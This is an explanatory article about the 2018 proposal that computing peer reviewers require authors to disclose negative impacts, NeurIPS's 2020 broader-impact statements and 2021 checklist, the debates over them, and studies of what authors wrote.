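# The 2018 proposal that peer reviewers require discussion of negative impacts, and what followed

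## What the 2018 proposal asked of peer reviewers

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it or a public body funds it. Reviewers in computing mostly ask whether work is new and correct. In March 2018, twelve researchers led by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University proposed in a blog post, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018), that reviewers also ask whether authors have been candid about the harm their work might do. The idea spread, and in 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required a statement of broader impact in every paper. A year later it replaced the statement with a question on a checklist.

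### The gate and who keeps it

Computing researchers usually submit their finished papers to conferences. Volunteers from the same field read each paper and recommend a decision, area chairs weigh the reviews, and a few program chairs run the process. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs and four program chairs, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

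Authors have a strong reason to supply what reviewers ask for, because a decision at a major conference can matter a good deal to their careers. Many branches of computing treat conference papers as equal to journal articles or better, as Zorn, Conte and colleagues explained in *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (2020). Major conferences also reject most submissions. CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, accepted 760 of 3,126 submissions in 2020. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

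Anyone can post a paper to an open repository without peer review. Zorn and colleagues reported that AI papers on arXiv, the main repository, rose from roughly 500 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2017. Reviewers therefore have more control over a paper's prestige than over its circulation, so a rule they enforce can change what ambitious authors write but can't keep a dangerous method off the internet.

The post came from the Future of Computing Academy, a group for young professionals within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM is a professional body with about 100,000 members, many of them ageing. Its president, Vicki Hanson, announced the Academy in the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, in early 2017. She expected members in their twenties and early thirties, and described membership as a service commitment rather than an award. The inaugural class had 46 members,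 according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sun Young Park selected for prestigious ACM initiative* (2017). They first met that June, and many of them agreed that computer science had to do more about its side effects. Months of discussion followed, according to the University of Bremen, coauthor Johannes Schöning's university, and the post appeared on the Academy's blog on 29 March 2018.

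The proposal had no official force. A note at the end described the Academy's posts as meant to start discussion, not as formal recommendations. The authors asked readers who were reviewers to apply the idea to the papers already in their review queues.

### The argument

The proposal starts from the observation that computing researchers' papers and grant applications advertise expected benefits to society and leave out expected harms, a habit it describes as wearing "rose-colored glasses". Such harms were in the news in early 2018. Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data had just become a scandal, and a fitness app's map had revealed the location of military sites. About half of the post's 38 references are to newspapers, magazines and broadcasts. Schöning compared the gap between the papers and the news to a medical profession that wrote up the benefits of treatments and ignored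 the side effects.

Urging authors to discuss harms would probably not close that gap on its own, since an author who volunteers them gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper while rivals keep quiet. Reviewers can change this if they all expect papers to discuss harms, because leaving them out then becomes the risky choice. Hecht and colleagues therefore recommended that reviewers make authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support the discussion with citations, as they would any other claim.

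How much the proposal required depended on the meaning of "reasonable". As a first test, the authors suggested significant media coverage. If the press has reported widely on a kind of harm, researchers whose work might contribute to it should address it. A paper on generative models, which produce synthetic text or images, would have to discuss damage to democratic debate and to privacy. The test is easy to apply, and it answers the complaint that nobody can list every consequence of an algorithm. But it would miss truly new dangers, because the press reports on harms after they have happened or after somebody with a platform has started to worry about them.

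They wanted the press to hold computing research to the same standard. Technology reporters, they thought, were already well ahead of the researchers.

### Misrepresenting harm and doing harm

A reviewer might reject work because its authors hid the likely harms, or because the harms are too great. Hecht and colleagues treated these two reasons very differently, but many later arguments about impact statements don't distinguish between them.

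The proposal asked reviewers to reject a paper over its negative impacts only if it failed to disclose them. One example is a hypothetical paper that predicts illness from people's social media posts or patterns of movement. Its authors promise earlier diagnosis but don't mention that large numbers of people could be tracked or that insurers might use the predictions. Reviewers would reject it for misdescribing its impacts. To be accepted, it would need a rigorous discussion of privacy, security and discrimination. An argument that the benefits outweigh the harms would be "advisable (although not required)". A paper that frankly described a net negative impact should still be published, but the researcher's choice of project would count against them later, when others judged their career.

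In 2020, shortly before NeurIPS authors wrote their first statements, the proposers repeated that reviewers should evaluate submissions on "the *rigor with which they disclose their impacts*", not on the impacts themselves. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, quotes the passage.

The authors wanted reviewers to judge grant proposals more harshly than completed papers. They reasoned that no researcher is entitled to public money for work against the public interest, so reviewers should be "very critical" of proposals whose net impact is likely to be negative. If the applicants could not make a reasonable case for a net benefit, even allowing for future research and policy, the funder should decline. The difference makes sense because the knowledge in a completed paper already exists and a frank account of its dangers may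 help others prepare for them, whereas a grant pays for work that has not yet been done.

The proposal illustrates its rule for grants with an example from home care. Suppose a team asks a national funder, such as the US National Science Foundation, for money to develop robots that would look after older adults and people with physical disabilities. Under the norms of 2018, the team would write that the robots will cut the cost of care and spare workers "repetitive" or "time-consuming" tasks. It would leave out what happens to those workers if the project succeeds. More than a million people worked in home health care in the United States at the time, and according to the proposal, their taxes would probably be helping to pay for research that threatened their income.

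Under the new rule, reviewers would reject that application for misrepresenting its impacts. To succeed, the team would have to discuss job losses rigorously, then show either that the project already does more good than harm or what further work would make it do so. That work could be technical, such as designing machines that assist an aide instead of replacing one, or a matter of policy, such as funding retraining.

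The second route makes the test much easier to pass than it sounds. Almost any project would show a net benefit if its authors could assume a good enough policy to go with it, and the roboticists have no power to enact the policy. The example also omits the hardest step, which is weighing cheaper care for clients against lost wages for aides, and reviewers with expertise in robotics have no special skill at that.

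### What the authors expected to happen

Hecht and colleagues hypothesized that the change would "force" researchers to consider the negative impacts of their work more deeply, and would create incentives for research and policy that alleviate computing's harms. In their example from computer hardware, people who work on data storage and graphics processors would have to acknowledge that cheap storage encourages companies to collect everything about their users and keep it forever. They would then list remedies, such as software that automates compliance with European data protection law, or improvements to such laws, which would also serve as research ideas for others.

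In 2020, Hecht stressed to Quartz that researchers who must disclose harms in paper after paper will start to choose different projects: "I think that's going to affect people's decisions."

Some of these expectations are easier to check than others. Anyone can read the published statements and judge how much thought went into them. Changes in what people choose to study or what legislators do would take years to appear and would have many other possible causes.

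### Four objections the authors foresaw

The proposal limited the duty to reasonable impacts, which answers much of the most obvious objection, that nobody can predict what research will lead to. Zhedong Zheng, then a doctoral student in Sydney, worked on software that follows a person from one camera feed to another, and said of people who misuse technology, "We cannot control them." That may well be true, but the proposal asked for disclosure, and a repressive government's use of such software is not hard to foresee. The objection is still strong for abstract work many steps from any application, and for grants, where a reviewer needs some idea of how large each effect will be as well as a list of them.

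People also disagree about what counts as harm. The post's references include an article endorsing the view of Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer at Google, that privacy may be an anomaly, and a rebuttal of that view. Such disagreement matters less for papers, because reviewers who disagree about the value of privacy can still agree that an author has ignored it. It matters more for grants, because judging *net* impact requires weighing benefits against harms, and people with different values will weigh them differently.

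The transition could also be unfair, because the proposers invited individual reviewers to start at once, so two similar papers could meet different standards depending on who read them. Peer review already has this problem. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the fate of papers near the line between acceptance and rejection depended largely on which reviewers they drew, and NeurIPS submissions have since grown from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. The proposers addressed the unfairness partly by asking reviewers to take a lenient, "big tent" approach while norms develop. That would help, but it is hard to reconcile with their worked examples, in which reviewers reject "many" health papers and automation proposals. Lenient reviewers also give authors little reason to change. A rule that binds a whole conference from a set date seems better, and program chairs would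 have to impose it.

The last worry was boilerplate, stock paragraphs that authors paste from one paper to the next. The demand for rigour is some protection, since a reviewer can send back a discussion that would fit any paper in the field. But the proposal looks weakest here, because reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and few have training in social impact. The media-coverage test makes boilerplate more likely. If the harms that count are the ones in the news, every paper on generative models needs roughly the same two paragraphs. Later studies of the published statements measured how common boilerplate was.

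In *On the Utility of Lay Summaries and AI Safety Disclosures*, Schmaltz (2018), then at Harvard, made the similar suggestion that papers on language technology include a short account of how the system might fail. Schmaltz saw the same danger, that this could become a "mechanical exercise" which authors and readers would ignore. To prevent this, Schmaltz proposed a growing shared set of difficult test cases, so that authors would have new results to report each time. Schmaltz also wanted the disclosures to be voluntary, outside peer review, and tried first at a workshop. That avoids the unfairness of uneven enforcement but gives up the pressure that Hecht's group relied on.

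### Reception in 2018 and 2019

Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, summarised the post within three weeks in *Import AI*, a widely read newsletter (Clark, 2018). He welcomed more effort on the downsides of research but called the advice on refusing grants "acutely dangerous", because he thought forbidden research probably creates more problems than it solves. "Forbidden" is a little strong for a rule about public money, though the difference may be slight for an academic without other funding. Clark raised no such objection to disclosure. That August, in Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), he called researchers' reluctance to engage with ethics "frankly shocking".

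Axios also found a long and combative thread about the proposal on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where one commenter objected that "Engineers are not philosophers". Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, took the other side. He had added a note about possible harms to a paper on a computer-vision algorithm after a member of the military spoke enthusiastically about using it on drone footage. *Nature* also covered the proposal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on AI's risks to humanity's survival, reprinted part of the proposal as a story "already well told".

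Williams and Gilbert (2019) shared the proposal's goal, but in *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform* they doubted that most researchers know enough about history and activist movements to recognise the impacts that matter to marginalised people. They drew on feminist theory and disability studies, particularly Donna Haraway's idea of "situated knowledges", which holds that what people can know depends on their social position, and applied it in case studies of research ethics. Much of the work they cite concerns technology for autistic people.

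Their doubt is more serious than the complaint about prediction, because the harms may be visible to the people who bear them. It is also a reason not to use media coverage as a test. They cite a 2018 NBC News story headed "Google Glass offers hope to kids with autism", and a reviewer guided by such headlines would see no harm for the authors to discuss. Requiring a paragraph on harms does not supply the missing knowledge, and reviewers from the same community as the authors are likely to miss the same harms.

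The Academy did not last long enough to pursue any of this. It recruited a second cohort, and its members worked on pilot projects such as podcasts and crash courses in AI, as described in ACM-W Europe's *ACM Announces New Members of Future of Computing Academy*. The ACM's Council then approved the Academy's dissolution, effective September 2021. Hecht and his coauthors placed an archival copy of their post on arXiv that December. Moshe Vardi, a senior editor of the ACM's magazine, had contributed to the group's discussions and was thanked in the post. In a 2022 column, *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members*, he complained that the ACM had dissolved the Academy "quite stealthily" and that its website no longer held any trace of it. He also complained that when he gave the ACM's leaders a task force's recommendations on social responsibility in April 2019, the response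 was "a thundering silence".

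## How NeurIPS adopted a version in 2020 and replaced it in 2021

The Academy could only invite reviewers to change their habits, but NeurIPS could set rules for everyone who submitted a paper. In February 2020 its program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, used the *Call For Papers* (2020) to require a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

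An FAQ from NeurIPS (2020) made an exception for work that was very theoretical, or so general that its authors foresaw no particular application. They could write that a discussion was not applicable, and the FAQ supplied the wording, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, it provided a template with blanks for a positive impact, a negative impact and the possible consequences of the system failing. These examples presumably helped people who had never written an impact statement, but they were also boilerplate.

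The organisers seem not to have decided at first whether reviewers would see the statements. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reported that Michael Littman, the communications chair, said the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to protect the authors' anonymity. The FAQ later told authors to include them for review.

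### What NeurIPS could reject a paper for

NeurIPS promised in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact section. But it warned in the call for papers that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for example if the work reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to cause harm.

These two rules are compatible if the impact statement and the work are judged separately. NeurIPS could then reject a harmful project, but not a good paper with a bad statement. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had a question for each. Reviewers answered "yes", "no" or "only partially" to whether the authors had adequately addressed the impact of their work. They then answered whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and had to keep their overall rating independent of that answer. If the area chair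 shared a concern, the paper went to reviewers with expertise in ethics.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern, pointed out a flaw in this arrangement in a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. A reviewer who had noticed nothing wrong might learn of a danger from the author's candid statement and then flag the paper. Authors who knew of an obscure risk were therefore slightly safer not mentioning it, which is the incentive that Hecht's group had set out to remove.

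The 2020 call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, and the chairs' own figures, which Hullman reproduced, show that they rejected four papers over ethics. They rejected none for leaving out the statement, although they required one in the final version of every accepted paper. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022, title shortened) says instead that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year.

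### How much the rule owed to the proposal

The best evidence of influence is in the FAQ, which referred authors to the white paper and a blog post by Hecht and his colleagues for "additional motivation and general guidance." The post was a guide for NeurIPS authors. In it, Hecht remarked that the conference's leaders "should probably address this directly," then gave his own group's view of what reviewers should do. He seems to have been writing as an outsider who did not know what the chairs had in mind.

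The FAQ also recommended *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, so the conference left much of the explaining to other people. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, who wrote the guide, hoped the exercise would gradually teach machine-learning researchers about governance and bring them closer to policymakers. When Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of the statements, they found the organisers' intended outcomes ambiguous and took their list of goals from Hecht's proposal.

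None of this establishes that the proposal caused the rule. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the organisers' announcement, which gives the field's growing effect on society as the reason to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), a workshop held at the conference, linked the rule to worries about harmful research, some of it published at NeurIPS. Deborah Raji, one of the workshop's organisers, had given VentureBeat the example of an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation on social media. The phrase "broader impacts" was also familiar from the US National Science Foundation, which uses it as one of two criteria for judging grant applications.

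The proposal clearly shaped how NeurIPS explained its rule and probably helped inspire the rule itself. But NeurIPS had been embarrassed by some of its own papers and might have done something similar anyway. The 2021 chairs listed "ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts" among their inspirations. They may well have meant the 2018 post, although the ACM never made it official guidance.

The two also differ a good deal in content.

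| | 2018 proposal | NeurIPS rule, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Any reviewer who wants to | Program chairs, for the whole conference |
| Evidence | Citations, as for any other claim | No stated standard; reviewers judge whether the section is adequate |
| Penalty for hiding harms | Rejection | None for the statement alone |
| Penalty for harmful work | None at the paper stage | Possible rejection |
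| Grants | Covered, with a stricter test | Not covered |

NeurIPS reversed the proposal's approach to penalties. It solved the problem of uneven enforcement by applying the requirement to everyone at the same deadline. But it gave up most of the pressure to discuss negative impacts, because the proposal depended on making it risky to leave them out.

A conference has little influence over grants, so its requirements mostly take effect late in the research process. As Prunkl and colleagues pointed out, authors submit a paper after they have finished the research. Any change they make then comes too late to affect what they chose to build.

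### The dispute over adoption

Prunkl and colleagues were hardly hostile to the rule, since five of the six had also worked on the Centre's guide, but they thought the rule's success was "by no means guaranteed".

They argue for it partly because researchers who build a method understand its technical limits and can often guess at its applications, so they may spot a risk well before a regulator does. An early warning gives other researchers time to work on a fix and legislators time to write a law. A large collection of statements would also reveal where the field agrees about risks and where it doesn't. Some researchers who have to think about impacts every year may eventually choose different projects, as Hecht also hoped.

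They worried most that the statements would be bad and that people would believe them. A few speculative paragraphs could give readers a false sense of security, or suggest that anyone can quickly assess a technology's social effects. They noted that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a section on whether a fairness algorithm is computationally feasible. Researchers might come to resent the subject, or divide over it along political lines. A separate section could also make ethics look like an afterthought. Britain's main research funder had dropped its own "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to build impact into their projects.

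The most useful evidence they cite is an experiment by Owen and Goldberg with a British research council. Applicants for nanoscience grants had to list possible environmental, health and societal risks. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. It was only a pilot, but it should worry supporters of the 2018 proposal's plan for grants as well as those of the NeurIPS rule, because asking early did not help applicants who had no idea how to answer.

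Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, attributed the difficulty of foreseeing harms to what the writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination. They thought existing research on bias, fairness and transparency could help authors see harms they would otherwise miss.

Prunkl and colleagues recommended that conferences explain what the statements are for and how reviewers judge them, provide training and examples, and bring in outside experts. They also suggested awarding prizes for good statements and encouraging authors to cite one another's statements, since researchers care about citations. Guidance is hard to write because detailed instructions encourage boilerplate and vague ones lead to poor work. The 2020 NeurIPS guidance had both problems, since it gave authors stock sentences to copy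 and explained very little about the statements' purpose.

Other researchers objected to the rule itself. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto said it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and argued that social impact was a subject for specialists. He also suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own effects on society. Joseph Redmon, who had once added a note about harms to his own vision paper, replied that he had since given up computer-vision research over its possible dangers. He thought almost no work on facial recognition would get published if people took broader impacts seriously.

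Raji called the view that only specialists should assess impacts "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She argued that companies put new methods to use so quickly that their inventors have to think about the consequences. This is a good argument that researchers have a duty to do so, but part of Grosse's complaint was that they would do it badly. Raji partly conceded this, saying that her own education had not given her a vocabulary for these questions.

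The argument became much more hostile in December. Pedro Domingos, a retired professor at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that it was "alarming" for NeurIPS to reject papers after ethics reviews, and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI at Accenture, replied that "Qualitative methods have rigor" and that critics like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in them. The leaders of Domingos's former department objected to his tone and his dismissal of concerns about marginalised groups. They said that research with potential harms can still be valuable, but that nobody should be excused from considering those harms. Oren Etzioni, another retired Washington professor, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI was "absolutely essential", but agreed with Domingos about online attacks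 and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

Domingos made his case at greater length in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator Australia, 2020). He complained that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social goods and evils. That overstates the burden, since one sentence was enough for work with no foreseeable application. His question about ideology is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to ethics review, where somebody has to decide which harms are unacceptable. It would apply less to a rule that required only disclosure, as the 2018 proposal did for papers.

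### The checklist of 2021

The 2021 program chairs replaced the separate section with a checklist. They had read authors' answers to a survey, followed the discussions at the 2020 workshop and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. According to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider these matters while they were still writing the paper, so they put the checklist in the paper template.

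The 2021 checklist covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and it built on a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. One item concerned potential negative impacts. In the 2023 version, as Hullman quoted it in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, authors had to answer, if appropriate to the paper's scope, "did you discuss potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The question no longer mentioned positive impacts. That seems sensible, because the original complaint was about papers that advertised only benefits.

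Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and add a short justification. Beygelzimer and colleagues generally preferred a "yes", but wrote that a "no" was to be expected in some cases and was "not a grounds for rejection". An author could therefore comply fully by stating that the paper did not discuss harms. That answer still recorded the omission as a choice, which a reviewer could ask about.

Authors who did discuss harms could do so anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit, which it had not in 2020. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but had no way to reserve it for that purpose. A paragraph about surveillance now took space from another experiment or a longer proof, which most authors know reviewers prefer.

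The new instructions to reviewers were an improvement. The chairs wrote that authors "should be rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations and potential harms. This partly addressed Hullman's worry about candid authors, although the program chairs could still reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Readers of the published papers might not see the completed checklist, because NeurIPS encouraged authors to include it as an appendix but did not require it.

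### The rules since 2021

NeurIPS has kept this arrangement. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2025) again told authors that they do not need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider negative impacts, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. For the 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers that a "no" answer to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and again asked them to reward candour. Under the NeurIPS (2026) template, the checklist still does not count towards the page limit.

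Under the checklist instructions in circulation by April 2026, NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Attaching the checklist and answering "no" carries no such firm penalty.

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, went back to the older NeurIPS model. By early 2024 it required an impact statement in a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. It asked for "the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects", and repeated NeurIPS's 2020 wording about future consequences. Authors with little to add could use a ready-made text, which said that their paper aimed to advance machine learning and had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned them to think before using it, since the statement would be visible if somebody later flagged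 the paper for ethics review.

Hullman found the stock text slightly amusing and proposed that authors discuss impacts along with related research, citing critical work by people who study those impacts. Machine-learning researchers already know how to survey a literature, and they expect reviewers to complain about a missing reference. The change would restore something like the standard of evidence in the 2018 proposal. A commenter replied that it would lead to "citation manufacturing", in which thousands of authors would copy the same few references at the deadline, regardless of quality. The commenter wanted evidence first, and suggested that NeurIPS excuse a random half of its papers from the requirement and compare the papers' effects a year later. Hullman doubted that the statements were useful but expected them to stay, and was less pessimistic about the citations.

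The NeurIPS checklist also spread to research on language technology. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for that field's main conferences, says its own checklist is "largely based on" the 2021 version. It expects authors to discuss any potential positive or negative impacts in the paper and complete the form. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the completed checklist must appear as an appendix to each paper accepted at EMNLP, one of those conferences, starting in 2025.

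## What authors wrote: studies of the published statements

NeurIPS required a statement in every accepted paper, so its 2020 proceedings contain 1,898 short texts in which machine-learning researchers discuss the social effects of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford examined the statements in 35 papers that authors had posted before the conference. Two larger studies followed in 2021. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all the statements and measured their length, vocabulary and opt-outs. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes, stopping at 300 because further statements were adding little.

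### How much authors wrote

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. NeurIPS had referred authors to an example of 191 words. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States averaged 182 words, and those from China averaged 135. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the gap might reflect American companies' ethics policies, or that Americans find it easier to write in English.

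About 10% of papers (185) opted out. The researchers treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs, so the share could be from 7% to 11% depending on how the ambiguous ones are classified. If anything, this method undercounts opt-outs, because it would treat an 80-word explanation that the work had no consequences as a real attempt.

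Opt-outs were most common in theory (25%) and optimization (24%), and rare in applications (2%) and research on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). One would hope for this pattern, since NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work. More surprisingly, three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement anyway. Statements averaged 166 words in computer vision papers and 223 in language papers, even with the longest statement of all excluded from the language average.

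The statement in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy consumption. Some of the paper's 31 authors had worked mainly on these questions, and one, Jack Clark, had objected to the 2018 advice on grants. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The shortest statements consisted only of the words "Not applicable".

Effort alone doesn't explain these two extremes. Few research groups can assign people to study their project's social effects, and two words may be about right for a theorem. Researchers can tell from the statements how many authors discussed impacts, which impacts they chose and how favourably they described them, but not whether an author thought hard and wrote little, or whether the thinking changed anything in the project.

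There are reasons to doubt that writing a statement often changed the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the research was already well advanced. Revised text is also weak evidence of revised research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that after reviewers at another conference, ICLR, raised ethical concerns, authors left the methods and procedures in question unchanged in 83% of 446 resubmitted papers.

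### What they wrote about

The table shows the share of the 300 statements in which Nanayakkara and colleagues found each of nine themes, and whether authors mostly treated each theme as a technical or a social matter.

| Theme | Share of statements | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Technical |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Both |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | Technical |
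| Privacy | 19.3% | Social |
| Generalizability | 15.3% | Technical |
| Accuracy | 12.7% | Technical |
| Environment | 10% | Social |
| Labour | 6.3% | Social |
| Media and misinformation | 6% | Social |

The most common impact authors described was that a method ran faster or used fewer resources. Some explained why this would matter to people outside the field, for example because it would cut energy use, but others assumed that efficiency was good.

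These percentages count statements that raised a subject, whether or not they acknowledged any harm. The 19.3% for privacy includes authors who promised to protect it as well as those who warned of surveillance. The figure for bias also includes authors who meant statistical bias, and in some statements the intended sense was unclear.

Only 19 of the 300 statements mentioned labour, even though the 2018 proposal discussed at length how robots might take home-care workers' jobs. Some of those 19 authors expected their work to make people more productive. Labour may have come up so rarely because most NeurIPS papers present general methods, and it is hard to say whose job a better optimization algorithm threatens. Researchers may also have been less used to thinking about employment than about bias and privacy, which already had a technical literature.

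Later studies give each explanation some support. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, found that authors write about jobs when it is obvious whose jobs are affected. Eight of 29 substantive statements from ISMIR 2024, a conference on music information retrieval, mentioned the displacement of workers such as musicians and sound engineers. Seven of 13 statements in a separate set of prominent papers on music generation also did.

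In language technology, researchers seem to worry about somewhat different things from other people. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023. The most frequent concerns included bias, misuse and privacy. They also surveyed 200 people, and unemployment and the replacement of humans came up more often in the answers than in the statements. The respondents were recruited through social media and mailing lists and were mostly between 20 and 40, so they do not represent the general public well. But the result is consistent with Williams and Gilbert's concern in 2019 that researchers would miss harms that matter to people unlike themselves.

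The music papers also offer slight evidence that authors avoid subjects that could embarrass their employers. Copyright infringement was the most common concern at ISMIR, where 13 of the 29 statements mentioned it, but it appeared in only two of the 13 statements in the prominent papers. Twenty of the 25 prominent papers had an author from industry. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the problem at all, which seems plausible because an admission might be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

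### Benefits and harms

Ashurst and colleagues estimated the balance between positive and negative impacts by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" averaged 1.3 and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6. This is a crude proxy, as they acknowledge. An author can describe a benefit, such as a method helping hospitals, without using any of the listed words, and "positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning.

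In a close reading of the statements, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits, while others denied any harm ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"). Statements commonly listed several benefits and included a brief caveat near the end. One set of authors finished by conceding that any reinforcement learning method, including theirs, "runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

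Even so, the statements were an improvement on what came before. In a study that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite for comparison, Birhane and colleagues examined influential machine-learning papers and found that authors almost never openly considered benefits or harms to society. In 2020 many authors did, though often briefly.

### What happened when the statement became optional

NeurIPS dropped the mandatory section in 2021, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had contained something more than an opt-out.

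The two studies counted different things. Ashurst and colleagues excluded authors who merely denied that their work had consequences, but the phrase search in 2021 would include them. In the sample that Liu and colleagues then read closely, 7.8% of statements included the claim that theoretical work has no societal impact. The same search would have found nearly every paper in 2020, because the required heading contained one of the phrases, so the fall was even steeper when measured this way.

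The search could also have missed papers that discussed harms in other words. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers it did not flag and found no such discussion. If 22% of the unflagged papers did discuss harms, a sample of 12 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. But counting that 22% would raise the share only to about 48%, so differences in measurement cannot account for the drop.

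The cause is harder to identify because NeurIPS made several changes at once in 2021. It made the discussion optional, moved it inside the page limit, asked only about negative impacts and introduced a checklist with more guidance. An author who would have listed only benefits the year before now had nothing to report. Space probably mattered too, since nearly 29% of the papers with a discussion had it in the appendix, and the median discussion in the main text was 113 words.

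Evidence from the music conferences suggests that requiring a statement matters more than giving authors space for one. ISMIR gave authors an extra page for an optional ethics statement, yet only 37 of 133 papers (28%) had one. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, required a statement, and Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025. These are different communities, and NIME asked mostly for information that was easy to provide, such as funding sources and participants' consent. But ISMIR's 28% is close to the NeurIPS figure, so the page limit was probably not the main reason for the low rate at NeurIPS.

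In 2020, only about 9% of NeurIPS submissions lacked the required section, according to program chairs' figures quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, although the conference had promised not to reject a paper solely for omitting it. Most authors apparently follow such instructions without the threat of a severe penalty, at least to the extent of filling in the space.

Authors seem to say less about risks when they fill in a checklist. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the forms attached to EMNLP 2025 papers, where authors had to answer whether they had discussed potential risks. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the question, a figure that may combine "no" with "not applicable". Of those who answered "no", about one in six left the space for an explanation blank. Some "yes" answers were also unreliable, because the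 authors pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings.

### Remedies and who should carry them out

Some authors in 2020 suggested remedies, as Hecht's group had hoped. Nanayakkara and colleagues found advice on using AI safely and effectively in 62 of the 300 statements they studied, on fairness in 19, on privacy in 16 and on reducing environmental damage in three. The better suggestions were fairly specific, such as having a person check a model's output in personalized medicine, or developing ways to detect deepfakes. Others were little more than general advice to choose data wisely.

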